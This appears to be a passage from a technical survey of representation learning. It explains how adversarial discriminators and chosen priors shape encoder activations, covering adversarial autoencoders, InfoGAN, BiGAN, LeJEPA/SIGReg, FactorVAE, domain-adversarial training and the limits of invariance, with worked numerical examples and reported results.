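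Makhzani and colleagues combined the two priors. Their encoder produced a category and a list of continuous numbers, with a separate discriminator for each, and the decoder used both. A choice among a few categories cannot carry enough information to rebuild an image, so the remaining details have to go into the continuous part.

Trained on MNIST with 16 categories and no labels, this network put upright and tilted 1s in different categories and split the 2s by whether they had a loop. For scoring, each category took the true label of its most confidently assigned validation image. The error rate was 9.55% with 16 categories and 4.10% with 30. The categories followed the digits fairly closely, but a person would probably have called tilt a matter of style, and the prior can't encode that distinction.

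Labels can determine what the activations represent. When Makhzani and colleagues added a classification step with only 100 labelled digits, the error rate was 1.90%, compared with 25.80% for an ordinary network. In another experiment, the prior was a mixture of ten separate Gaussians, which the activations could match with the digits in any arrangement. They gave the discriminator the digit labels of 10,000 images so that each Gaussian would hold one digit.

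*Learning Priors for Adversarial Autoencoders* (2019) tried to avoid choosing the prior by hand. It added a network that transforms samples from a simple distribution into samples from a better prior, and trained this network to make the decoder's images resemble real ones. The method therefore ultimately relies on photographs as reference samples, and these are much easier to obtain than ideal codes.

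### InfoGAN and codes that can be recovered

The random input to a GAN's generator is also a kind of code. It follows the prior because it is sampled from it, but its individual dimensions may not correspond to separate features of the image, or the generator may hardly use it. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) divides the input into ordinary noise z and a short code c, and rewards the generator for producing images from which c can be recovered.

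The reward is based on mutual information, the amount by which seeing the image x reduces uncertainty about c:

I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c | x)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The second term is hard to calculate, so Chen and colleagues added a network Q that guesses the code from the image. Its performance gives a lower bound:

E[log Q(c | x)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; x)

E is the average over generated images. Training adjusts both the generator and Q to raise this bound, while the discriminator still classifies images as real or generated.

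With ten equally likely codes, H(c) is log 10, or about 2.30 nats. If the code has no effect on the images, Q's best prediction is a probability of 0.1 for each code, and the bound is −2.30 + 2.30, or zero. If Q always gives the correct code a probability of 0.9, the bound is −0.11 + 2.30, or about 2.20.

On MNIST, the bound quickly reached its maximum of about 2.30. An ordinary GAN's images contained little information about the code. InfoGAN's ten-way code mostly corresponded to the ten digits. After Chen and colleagues matched each of the code's values to a digit, the code classified test images with a 5% error rate. Two continuous codes controlled the digit's slant and width.

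The mutual-information term does not refer to digits, though, so any ten groups of images that Q could tell apart would score just as well. Chen and colleagues chose a ten-way code because they knew that MNIST contains ten digits.

### BiGAN and the discriminator that sees pairs

In an adversarial autoencoder, the discriminator receives only the code. Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Learning*, gave the discriminator the data and the code together. Their network, the bidirectional GAN or BiGAN, has an encoder E, which turns images into codes, and a generator G, which turns codes into images. The discriminator has to distinguish two kinds of pair:

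- a real image with the code that the encoder gives it, (x, E(x));
- a code drawn from the prior with the image that the generator makes from it, (G(z), z).

The encoder and generator are trained together to make the pairs indistinguishable. *Adversarially Learned Inference* (2016) proposed the same design independently.

At the exact optimum, the encoder and generator must invert each other, even though neither receives the other's output. Suppose the encoder gives a photograph of a dog the code 7, but the generator turns 7 into a cat. The dog photograph paired with 7 can then come only from the encoder, so a perfect discriminator will always recognise it. The pair can fool the discriminator only if the generator turns 7 into that same dog photograph, so G(E(x)) = x. The same argument starting from a code gives E(G(z)) = z.

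The formal proof follows the one for ordinary GANs, except that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is now between two distributions of pairs.

This requirement is stronger than matching the codes alone because it ties each code to an image, but it still does not determine which code the dog gets. It also depends on a perfect discriminator. With a discriminator of limited size, the objective allows codes that are practically meaningless.

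Donahue and colleagues found that, in practice, encoders and generators were approximate inverses but rarely exact ones. To test the encoder's features, they froze its convolutional layers, which process the image, and trained three further layers to classify objects in PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of photographs containing 20 kinds of object. BiGAN's features scored 48.7% on the benchmark's precision measure, compared with 16.0% for an autoencoder and 78.8% for a network pretrained on labelled photographs. A simpler alternative, an encoder that learned to recover the codes behind an ordinary GAN's images, scored 47.9%, so most of the benefit may not have come from judging pairs.

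Rubenstein, Li and Roblek (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Generative Models with Encoders*, found that encoding a real image with BiGAN and decoding the result usually gave a plausible image, but often one that differed considerably from the original. They point out that BiGAN's training never calculates G(E(x)) or E(G(z)), so it never directly penalises a poor reconstruction. Adding a reconstruction loss for the encoder helped. Training an encoder to invert an ordinary GAN gave reconstructions about as good as BiGAN's.

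### BigBiGAN and the methods that replaced it

In *Large Scale Adversarial Representation Learning*, Donahue and Simonyan (2019) rebuilt BiGAN around BigGAN, a much stronger image generator. Their version, BigBiGAN, added discriminator terms that scored the image alone and the code alone.

They evaluated it with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen network's activations, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The probe chose the right category 61.3% of the time, compared with 31.0% for the original BiGAN. This roughly matched the best label-free method of the time.

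Much of the improvement came from larger networks. With a smaller encoder, BigBiGAN scored 56.6%. In separate experiments, the extra discriminator terms raised accuracy only from 46.7% to 48.1%, while cutting the generator to a third of its capacity lowered accuracy from 48.1% to 43.6%. Donahue and Simonyan concluded that a good image generator is important for learning a good encoder, although training with the smallest generator was also unstable.

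BigBiGAN's reconstructions also differed from the originals. The reconstruction of a dog photograph often showed a different dog of a similar breed, facing the same way. Donahue and Simonyan interpret this as a sign that the encoder records the kind of object in a picture and ignores fine detail. This is useful for classification but falls short of the exact inversion the theory describes.

Encoders trained without a generator or discriminator have since done much better. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) reports linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet of 78.2% for DINO, 79.3% for I-JEPA and 79.8% for iBOT. These methods train an encoder on several views of the same image, such as different crops, so that the representation, or embedding, of one view predicts that of another.

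An encoder could satisfy this goal by giving every image the same embedding, a failure known as collapse. DINO and similar methods avoid it with training tricks, such as a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder that supplies the targets. A chosen prior can also prevent collapse, because identical embeddings cannot match a spread-out distribution.

### The argument for an isotropic Gaussian

In most of the work described so far, the designer simply picked a prior. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue in *LeJEPA* that when nobody knows what an encoder will be used for, the best prior for its embeddings is an isotropic Gaussian, which has equal variance in every direction.

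The argument assumes that someone will later freeze the encoder and train a simple probe on its embeddings for an unknown task. It compares embeddings with the same total variance. For linear probes, it also assumes that the embeddings contain the same information, so only the shape of their distribution differs.

Two uncorrelated units could have variances of 1.5 and 0.5, or of 1 and 1. When a linear probe estimates one weight for each unit from noisy labels, the uncertainty of each weight is inversely proportional to the unit's variance. The total uncertainty is therefore proportional to 1/1.5 + 1/0.5, or 2.67, in the unequal case and to 2 in the equal case. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for a fixed total variance, equal variances minimise the total uncertainty.

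People often add a penalty on large weights, which shrinks the estimates towards zero. If the penalty's strength is half the number of training examples, the probe recovers a fraction v/(v + 0.5) of the true weight for a unit with variance v.

| Unit's variance | Share of the true weight recovered |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 75% |

Compared with equal variances, unequal variances hurt tasks that depend on the low-variance unit and help tasks that depend on the high-variance unit. Balestriero and LeCun prove that unequal variances always hurt at least one task, so the argument for equal variances is about the worst case.

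These results don't favour a Gaussian over the many other distributions with equal variances. The case for a Gaussian comes from probes that predict a label by averaging the labels of nearby embeddings. If embeddings are denser on one side of a point than on the other, the average is biased towards the labels on the denser side. For small neighbourhoods, the resulting error depends on how steeply the density changes relative to its value. Among distributions with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimises this quantity. For a related probe that gives closer neighbours more weight, Balestriero and LeCun minimise an upper bound on the error instead of the error itself.

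The theory justifies a Gaussian prior for a designer who knows nothing about the task and wants protection against the worst possible one, but it does not show that a Gaussian is best for typical tasks.

### SIGReg, a test without a discriminator

Balestriero and LeCun use a formula called sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation, or SIGReg, at each training step to make embeddings Gaussian.

1. Choose several hundred or more random directions in the embedding space.
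2. Project every embedding in the batch onto each direction, which gives one number per image per direction.
3. For each direction, measure how far these numbers are from a standard Gaussian.
4. Average the results and use the average as a loss.

Two distributions are the same if their projections match in every direction, by the Cramér-Wold theorem. Each training step checks only a sample of directions, but sampling new ones every time covers more of the space as training continues.

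The measurement in step 3 is the Epps–Pulley test. For N projected numbers u₁, …, u_N, it first calculates

φ(t) = (1/N) Σⱼ exp(i t uⱼ)

where i is the square root of −1. For a standard Gaussian, the corresponding function is exp(−t²/2). The test squares the gap between the two functions, weights it and adds it up over a range of values of t. If an encoder has collapsed and every projection is zero, φ(t) is 1 for every t. The Gaussian's value is 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 2, so the gaps are large.

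The formula is fixed, so there is no second network to train or keep in balance with the first. Its gradient with respect to each projected number is also bounded. Some earlier methods matched only the averages and variances, which is simpler but misses some distortions. Balestriero and LeCun give the example of two units whose joint values form an X. Each unit alone looks Gaussian and the two are uncorrelated, but projections in some directions reveal the X. When they placed this shape in two of 512 dimensions and adjusted the samples to minimise SIGReg, using 16 new directions per step, the X gradually spread out into a Gaussian.

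The full method, LeJEPA, adds SIGReg to a prediction loss that pulls together the embeddings of different views of an image. A weight λ balances the two terms. LeJEPA did not collapse without the usual tricks for preventing it, and it worked on about 50 network designs without modification. Its best linear probe on ImageNet reached 79% accuracy. The best of the small encoders trained with LeJEPA directly on galaxy images outperformed leading general-purpose models trained on ordinary photographs.

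LeJEPA's training loss also tracks accuracy on later tasks unusually closely. The rank correlation between them was about 85%, or nearly 99% after adjusting for λ, so researchers can use the loss to compare encoders without labels.

Other researchers have adopted SIGReg. For example, *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) used it to prevent collapse in a model of wearable sensor data, without a reconstruction loss or a second encoder.

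### Objections to the isotropic Gaussian

Das and Chaudhari argue that SIGReg does not reliably produce an isotropic Gaussian, and that such a distribution would be the wrong goal anyway.

The first experiment tested whether SIGReg could detect a partial collapse, in which embeddings use only some of the available dimensions. It confined batches of 256 embeddings to 48 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to make SIGReg as small as possible. At the usual 5% threshold, the Epps–Pulley statistic accepted all of these batches as Gaussian, along with 90% of batches confined to 32 dimensions.

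Sampling noise can keep SIGReg from detecting partial collapse in small batches. When embeddings occupy only r of d dimensions, their variance differs from one random direction to another. Das and Chaudhari show that this variation is 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), or about 0.010 for 48 of 64 dimensions. In a batch of 256, even a true Gaussian varies by about 2/256, or 0.008, so partial collapse is hard to distinguish from chance. Testing more directions does not help, but a batch of 1,024 lowers the noise to 0.002, and SIGReg then detects the collapse. Complete collapse is much easier to detect, so this result does not undermine LeJEPA's main safeguard.

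They object to the goal itself because ambiguous images can link an embedding's length to its direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. The prediction loss for an image is roughly its embedding's squared length times the disagreement between the directions of its views. Suppose the disagreement is 1 for a clear image and 3 for an ambiguous one, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. The total loss is 4 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 7 if the clear image gets the greater length, and 1 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 13 if the ambiguous one does. The prediction loss is therefore lower when ambiguous images have shorter embeddings. Those embeddings also tend to lie in particular directions, between categories, so length comes to depend on direction.

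Das and Chaudhari found this link in trained LeJEPA encoders. To test whether it was harmful, they replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on the lengths, the directions and any dependence between them. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.0%, and then to 81.0% when they dropped the penalty on dependence. This is good evidence that the full Gaussian requirement is too strict for ordinary photographs, though it does not contradict the worst-case theorem.

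The final method, PolarReg, keeps the Gaussian's distributions of length and direction but lets the two depend on each other. The table compares probe accuracies on ImageNet. The encoders differ in size and training time, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

| Method | How it uses a prior | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BiGAN | Discriminator on pairs | 31.0% |
| BigBiGAN | Discriminator on pairs and on codes | 61.3% |
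| DINO | No chosen prior | 78.2% |
| PolarReg | Separate penalties on length and direction | 78.8% |
| LeJEPA | SIGReg | 79% |
| I-JEPA | No chosen prior | 79.3% |
| iBOT | No chosen prior | 79.8% |

A chosen prior can compete with the best of these methods, but it has not surpassed them on this test, and its clearer advantage is its simplicity.

### Which input gets which code

If the codes match the prior, they cannot collapse completely, and the code space has a known shape. In an adversarial autoencoder, this makes it possible to generate new images from random codes. With PolarReg, it makes an embedding's length a rough measure of confidence. A probe on one encoder was correct for 76.7% of all test images, but for 91.8% of the tenth of images with the longest embeddings. Short embeddings also helped identify unfamiliar images, such as chest X-rays. Because the designer chose the distribution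 of lengths, the cut-off for "short" was known before training.

Like any other reference population, the prior does not determine which input gets which code. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) proves a similar point about SIGReg and text. The embeddings of a passage and its continuation can approach equal variance in every direction while sharing almost no information. SIGReg would not penalize these embeddings, although they would be useless for predicting how the passage continues.

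Another part of the training therefore has to make the assignment. An adversarial autoencoder uses its reconstruction loss for this, sometimes with labels. LeJEPA uses its prediction loss, which requires views known to show the same thing.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, worked out when that knowledge is enough. They assume that a few hidden variables, such as an object's position and colour, generate each image, and that these variables change slightly between two views. Suppose each variable has a correlation of 0.9 between views. A unit that copies the variable also has a correlation of 0.9, but a unit that records a purely quadratic function of it has a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, and one that records a purely cubic function has 0.9³, or about 0.73. The prediction loss is lower when the correlation is higher, so training favours units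 that are linear in the true variables.

A perfectly trained LeJEPA encoder provably recovers all the true variables, up to a rotation or reflection, if they are independent and Gaussian and change between views in a particular way. The proof uses the regulariser only to make the units uncorrelated with equal variances, so it doesn't need the codes to be Gaussian. Within a broader class of worlds with independent variables and random noise, the guarantee provably holds only if the true variables are Gaussian. Variables in the real world often are not Gaussian. An object's category, for instance, is discrete.

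Even when the guarantee holds, each unit may mix several variables. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover the individual variables, leaving only their order and signs undetermined.

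## Comparing a network's activations with each other

When the designer knows only a property that the activations should have, both sets of samples that the discriminator compares can sometimes come from the network itself. One such property is independence, meaning that one unit's value gives no information about the others. Another is invariance to something irrelevant, such as which machine took a medical scan.

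A standard Gaussian prior also makes units independent, but it fixes the distribution of each unit, which comparing activations with each other does not. The drawback of comparing activations is that both sets of samples change whenever the encoder does.

### Predictability minimisation

Training a hidden layer against an adversary predates the GAN. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, gave each unit of a code its own predictor, a small network that guesses the unit's value from all the other units. The predictors learn to reduce their errors, while the encoder learns to increase them. Once the units are independent, a predictor can do no better than guess its unit's average.

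The aim is a factorial code, in which the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code's symbols. For example, if a scene contains several objects that move independently, the objects' positions are much better candidates for separate units than the pixels are, because the pixels of any one object change together.

Write yᵢ for the value of unit i, which lies between 0 and 1, and Pᵢ for its predictor's guess. Both sides use the same quantity, summed over units and training patterns:

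V = ½ Σ (Pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The predictors lower V and the encoder raises it. A perfect predictor outputs the unit's average value given the other units, and its mean squared error is then

Var(yᵢ) − Var(Pᵢ)

The encoder can therefore increase the error by making the unit vary more, which pushes its values towards 0 and 1 and makes it more informative. It can also make the predictions vary less, which makes the unit more independent of the others. The variance term prevents collapse, because a constant unit is independent of the others but has no variance.

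Schmidhuber gives an example with four patterns, which appear 1, 2, 2 and 4 times in every nine presentations. Two units can label them in several ways.

| Pattern | Appearances | Factorial code | Another code |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| b | 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| d | 4 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the factorial code, the first unit is 1 a third of the time whether the second unit is 0 or 1, so its predictor always outputs one third, and V is 2. In the other code, the first unit is 1 in four of the five presentations where the second is 1, but in only two of the four where the second is 0. The second unit therefore helps predict the first, and V falls to 1.9.

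Both codes identify every pattern, and their scores differ by only 5%, so gradient ascent can easily settle on the wrong one. In ten runs on these patterns, the network found a factorial code seven times. In the other three, it gave different patterns the same code.

The predictors need hidden layers of their own. Suppose two units behave like independent fair coin flips and a third is 1 exactly when they differ. The third unit is uncorrelated with either of the others, so a linear predictor detects no relationship, although the first two units determine the third.

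These experiments were tiny, and Schmidhuber only conjectured that the best-scoring code is factorial whenever a factorial code exists. In a later review, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, Schmidhuber (2019) cites a proof that covers only binary codes. He also responds to the 2014 paper that introduced GANs, which had described predictability minimisation as a regulariser for networks learning some other task. The 1992 experiments support Schmidhuber on this point, since their encoder had no other task.

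A GAN's discriminator compares two sets of samples, whereas each of these predictors compares a unit with the rest of the same code. Testing for independence with a discriminator therefore requires a way to produce codes whose units are independent by construction, to compare with the network's own codes.

### FactorVAE and the shuffled batch

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, produce such codes by taking a batch of real codes and randomly shuffling each unit's values across the batch, separately for each unit. Each unit keeps the same set of values, but they no longer depend on the values of the other units. A discriminator then learns to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, and the encoder learns to produce codes that the discriminator can't tell from shuffled ones.

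In this example, the batch has four items and the code has two units that always agree. The shuffle below swaps the second unit's values for items 2 and 3. The first unit's values can stay in place because only their order relative to the second unit's matters.

| Item | Real code | Shuffled code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

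Each unit is still 0 half the time and 1 the other half. But the codes (0, 1) and (1, 0) appear only in the shuffled set, so a discriminator can immediately recognise them as shuffled.

The discriminator's output also measures how dependent the units are. The standard measure is total correlation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of real codes, q(z), and the distribution q̄(z) that the codes would have if every unit kept its own distribution but the units were independent:

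TC = E[log(q(z)/q̄(z))]

where E is the average over real codes. It is zero only when the units are independent. Neither density is practical to calculate, because each depends on the whole dataset. But if D(z) is the estimated probability that a code is real, the best discriminator outputs

D*(z) = q(z)/(q(z) + q̄(z))

by the same argument as for an ordinary GAN. The probability that the code is shuffled is 1 − D*(z), or q̄(z)/(q(z) + q̄(z)). Dividing one by the other cancels the denominators:

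D*(z)/(1 − D*(z)) = q(z)/q̄(z)

The total correlation is therefore the average of log(D/(1 − D)) over real codes, and the encoder can lower it by gradient descent.

In the example, the code (0, 0) makes up half of the real codes and a quarter of the shuffled ones. For this code, the best discriminator outputs 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds, so the ratio D/(1 − D) is 2. The same is true of (1, 1). The average of log(D/(1 − D)) over real codes is therefore log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the correct mutual information for two units that carry the same one bit of information.

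A batch of four is too small in practice. There are six ways to arrange two 0s and two 1s, so one random shuffle in six would leave the second column unchanged and the shuffled codes identical to the real ones. Kim and Mnih used batches of 64 for codes of ten units.

Their full method, FactorVAE, adds the total correlation, times a weight γ, to the loss of a variational autoencoder. The alternative at the time was β-VAE, which simply increases the weight on the variational autoencoder's existing pull towards a Gaussian prior. Averaged over the dataset, that pull is the sum of two terms:

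I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the information that the code carries about the image, so penalising it more heavily makes reconstructions worse. Penalising the second term brings the overall distribution of codes closer to the prior p(z), which encourages independence. FactorVAE penalises dependence without the extra penalty on information.

Kim and Mnih tested both methods on 737,280 synthetic images of a shape that varied in type, size, rotation and position. To score an encoder, they generated groups of images that shared one factor, such as size, and found the unit that varied least within each group. The score is how accurately that unit identifies the shared factor. At about the same reconstruction error, FactorVAE averaged around 0.82 and β-VAE around 0.73. Neither reliably gave the type of shape its own unit, perhaps because shape type is discrete and the units are continuous.

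Training was stable even with a six-layer discriminator. Kim and Mnih attribute this to the codes, which have few dimensions and overlap with their shuffled versions, so the discriminator is less likely to become flat and cause vanishing gradients.

The discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives an exact formula for Gaussian codes, so estimates for them can be checked against the true value. For two units with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to −½ log(1 − ρ²), which is 0.51 nats when ρ is 0.8 and 0.14 nats when ρ is 0.5. In Kim and Mnih's experiments, the true value still fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ, so the discriminator's gradient was useful even though its estimate was wrong. But because the discriminator underestimates, a low estimate is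 weak evidence that the units are independent.

Even truly independent units may carry no information about the input. An encoder that outputs independent random noise, whatever its input, has zero total correlation, which is why the reconstruction loss is essential. Independent units may also not be the meaningful ones, since rotating a standard Gaussian code mixes its units but leaves them independent. This is a simple case of a general impossibility result for learning disentangled units without labels.

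Independence may also be the wrong goal. Kim and Mnih acknowledge that their definition suits synthetic data better than realistic data, in which factors are often correlated. For example, animals' heights and weights are correlated, so an encoder with one unit for each would have a high total correlation, and the penalty would push it to mix the two.

### Domain-adversarial training

A discriminator can help make a representation invariant by comparing activations from two groups of inputs. Suppose a network has to read house numbers in photographs, but the only labelled pictures are computer-generated. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) calls the labelled pictures the source domain and the unlabelled photographs the target domain. The discriminator predicts from the hidden layer which domain a picture came from, and the encoder learns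 to make it fail. The task head learns only from source labels, but if the activations for both domains have the same distribution, the photographs should produce activations like those it has learned to classify.

In the training step described earlier, the discriminator and the encoder are updated in turn. Ganin and colleagues update them together by placing a gradient reversal layer between them. This layer leaves the activations unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. In an earlier version of the work, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the layer also applies the weight λ, so it multiplies the gradient by −λ.

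For example, suppose the gradient of the task loss with respect to one activation is 0.1, and the gradient of the discriminator's loss is 0.3. Without the reversal, the encoder would receive 0.4 and lower the activation, which would make the domains easier to tell apart. With the reversal and λ = 1, it receives 0.1 − 0.3, or −0.2, and raises the activation. With λ = 0.2, it receives 0.1 − 0.06, or 0.04, and lowers the activation, as it would with the task gradient alone.

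This reversed loss is the original GAN loss, which gives a weak gradient when the discriminator is confident. Ganin and colleagues note that the usual replacement for that loss would work here too. They also start λ at 0 so that the encoder doesn't respond to an untrained discriminator. They raise it to 0.46 after a tenth of training and to 0.99 by halfway through.

The table shows the accuracy on images from the target domain. The last column is for networks trained on the target domain with its labels.

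| Source | Target | Source labels only | Domain-adversarial | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | MNIST digits over photographs | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic house numbers | Photographed house numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Photographed house numbers | MNIST digits | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic traffic signs | Real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

The improvements are large, but most results are still well below the last column. The method also failed to transfer from MNIST to photographed house numbers, where accuracy stayed at about 25%. A network trained on plain MNIST digits produced very different activations for the photographs, and the adversarial loss did not align the two in a way that helped classification.

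*SketchTransfer* (Lamb, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) set a harder test by training networks on labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches of the same kinds of object. The best method combined domain-adversarial training with several other techniques and classified 59% of sketches correctly, compared with 87% for a network trained on labelled sketches.

Activations may also transfer well without being invariant. Ganin and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that features from a type of denoising autoencoder helped product-review classifiers transfer from one kind of product to another, even though the kind of product was easier to identify from these features than from the raw data. Adding domain-adversarial training made the kinds of product harder to distinguish and usually improved accuracy a little more.

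### Professor Forcing

The two groups can also come from running the same network in two ways. A recurrent network that writes text keeps a hidden state, which it updates after every character. During training, it normally receives the correct previous character, a practice called teacher forcing. When it generates text by itself, it receives its own previous output. A small mistake can then put it into a hidden state that never occurred in training, which makes further mistakes more likely.

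*Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal et al., 2016) trains a discriminator D to classify whether a whole sequence of hidden states came from teacher forcing or free running. The teacher-forced states serve as the reference samples. The network minimises its usual prediction loss plus −log D on the free-running states, which moves them towards the teacher-forced ones. An optional extra term moves the teacher-forced states as well. Because the discriminator takes hidden states as input, its gradient does not have to pass through the discrete choice of each character.

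Lamb and colleagues used the discriminator's gradient only when its accuracy was above 75%, since a poor discriminator could do harm, and they stopped updating the discriminator when its accuracy exceeded 99%.

In a speech synthesis experiment, the average distance between a hidden state from training and one from free running fell from 22.8 to 16.4. Predictions improved much less. On a standard set of news text, the error fell from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, and a version that predicted whole words did not improve. Training took three times as long. Lamb and colleagues also report that generated samples looked or sounded better, especially long ones, where the method should help most. A measure of one-step prediction would not capture this improvement.

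### Keeping the future out of a latent action

*CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient reversal to a different kind of unwanted information. The system is meant to learn about actions from videos without action labels. An encoder takes two consecutive frames and produces a latent action, a list of 32 numbers that should represent what happened between them. A world model, which predicts how a scene will change, then has to produce the second frame from the first frame and the latent action.

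An encoder can make the prediction accurate by storing a compressed copy of the second frame in the latent action. That latent action would be useless in any other scene, whereas a latent action for "move left" should mean the same thing in a forest and in a cave.

To discourage the encoder from putting the scene into the latent action, Ayalew and colleagues run the world model a second time without the first frame. The model can't predict the next frame from a latent action that means "move left" without the current scene, so an accurate prediction suggests that the latent action contains the scene. A gradient reversal layer between the latent action and this second prediction trains the encoder to make the prediction less accurate. The weight on the reversed gradient rises gradually, on the schedule that Ganin and colleagues used.

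The adversary here is a predictor, as in predictability minimisation, and it uses no reference samples. The designers only need to know what the latent action should not reveal.

Ayalew and colleagues tested the learned world models by using them to plan towards a goal image. The comparison below removes only the reversed gradient.

| Environment | With the adversary | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter (a survival game) | 68.3% | 26.7% |
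| Jumper | 63.3% | 35.0% |
| Climber | 60.0% | 38.3% |
| Ninja | 56.7% | 25.0% |
| Pushing with a simulated robot arm | 63.7% | 17.0% |

CLAW also had a higher success rate than the three earlier methods in Crafter, Jumper and Ninja, though one of those methods did better in Climber. For a real robot, the researchers trained a policy to predict latent actions learned from videos of people, then fine-tuned it on the robot's own actions. This raised average progress on one task, pushing a packet of noodles, from 0.65 to 0.85 out of 1, but made little difference on an easier task.

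These results are good evidence that the adversary helps, but how it helps is less clear. Ayalew and colleagues measured leakage by moving latent actions between scenes with the same true action and checking how much worse the predictions became. Leakage was lower without the adversary in three of the four games, including Crafter, where it was 0.05 without the adversary and 0.28 with it.

They explain this by noting that the world model barely used the latent action without the adversary. A latent action that has little effect on the prediction can do little damage in the wrong scene. In Crafter, their measure of how strongly predictions depend on the latent action supports this, since it was 2.5 without the adversary and 8.3 with it. But the adversary was meant to prevent the opposite failure, in which the latent action contains too much information. The explanation is also less convincing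 for Climber, where the measure was 4.3 without the adversary and 5.8 with it. The experiment therefore shows that the adversary greatly improves planning, but not that it does so by removing information about the future frame.

### When the groups should differ

Invariance does harm when the groups differ in what the network has to predict. Suppose a hospital has one scanner in a general clinic, where 50% of the patients have a disease, and another in a specialist ward, where 90% do. The designer trains an encoder until its activations have exactly the same distribution for both scanners.

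Any classifier that reads those activations must then call the same fraction of patients ill in both places. Call that fraction r. If 50% of A's patients are ill, the classifier must be wrong about at least |r − 0.5| of them, and similarly about at least |r − 0.9| of B's. The sum of the two error rates is therefore at least

|r − 0.5| + |r − 0.9| ≥ 0.4

No choice of r can avoid this. Setting r to 0.7 only divides the error equally, with at least 20% in each place.

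The outcome is worse if only scanner A has labels, as in domain-adversarial training. A classifier that is perfect on A has r = 0.5, so it is wrong about at least 40% of B's patients, whereas calling all of them ill would be wrong about only 10%.

The adversarial loss penalises the best representation. A single unit that was 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones would solve the task for both scanners. But it would be 1 for 50% of scanner A's patients and 90% of scanner B's, so a discriminator could identify the scanner from it with 70% accuracy, and the encoder would learn to corrupt the unit.

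An imperfect match weakens the limit without removing it. If the best possible discriminator is 55% accurate, the predicted rates can differ by at most 0.1, and the errors must still add up to at least 0.3. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general bound of this kind:

error on A + error on B ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_features)²

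Each d is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups, one computed on the labels and the other on the activations. The bound applies when the labels differ at least as much as the activations do. Bringing the activations closer together lowers d_features and so raises the minimum error. With identical activations and rates of 50% and 90%, the bound is about 0.07, using base-2 logarithms. This is much weaker than the 0.4 from direct counting, but it implies the same conflict for any two groups whose label frequencies differ.

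The result shows a gap in the usual argument for domain-adversarial training. Ganin and colleagues rely on a theorem that the target error is at most the sum of four terms: the source error, a measure of how easily a classifier can separate the domains, a term that depends on sample size, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. Training reduces the first two. The fourth depends on the representation, so it may not stay small during training. In the hospital example, perfect matching raises it from zero to at least 0.4.

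If the designer knew the ward's disease rate, they could resample the clinic's patients to match it before comparing activations. The target domain has no labels, so this rate is usually unknown.

Enforcing invariance can lower accuracy even when the labels have the same frequency in every group, though some of that loss is avoidable. In the synthetic test by Chevalley and colleagues, full invariance came with an accuracy of only 54.2%. The test's equations make the label and the unwanted variable independent coin flips, and one of the three inputs was the label plus random noise. An encoder that kept only this input would have been perfectly invariant and about 69% accurate, so the strong penalty removed more information than invariance required.

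Chevalley and colleagues propose dividing the data at each step into two batches, each with a different random mixture of the groups, and matching the batches' activations. The mixtures differ less from each other than the groups do, so matching them constrains the encoder less. The method also needs only one comparison per step, whereas comparing every pair of ten groups would take 45.

### Information that the discriminator misses

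Even when invariance is the right goal, a discriminator at chance accuracy doesn't show that training has achieved it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tasks such as judging the sentiment of tweets, and used a discriminator to try to remove information about the author's race, gender or age from the hidden representation. By the end of training, the discriminator did no better than chance on held-out data.

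They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its representations of the same data. The classifier recovered the attribute with accuracy well above chance across several tasks, attributes and datasets. Using stronger discriminators, or several together, reduced the leakage but did not reliably eliminate it.

A likely reason is that the discriminator is trained against an encoder that keeps changing. The encoder only has to fool the current discriminator, which it can do by putting the information in a form that this discriminator has not learned to detect. A new classifier, by contrast, can be trained on a fixed representation for as long as necessary. Arjovsky and Bottou's new discriminators had the same advantage because the image generator was frozen while they trained.

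Invariance is best measured after training, with new classifiers, preferably of several kinds. If one recovers the attribute, the representation contains that information. If all fail, a more powerful classifier might still succeed, so a hospital that needs to guarantee that its representations don't reveal a patient's race cannot rely on this test alone.

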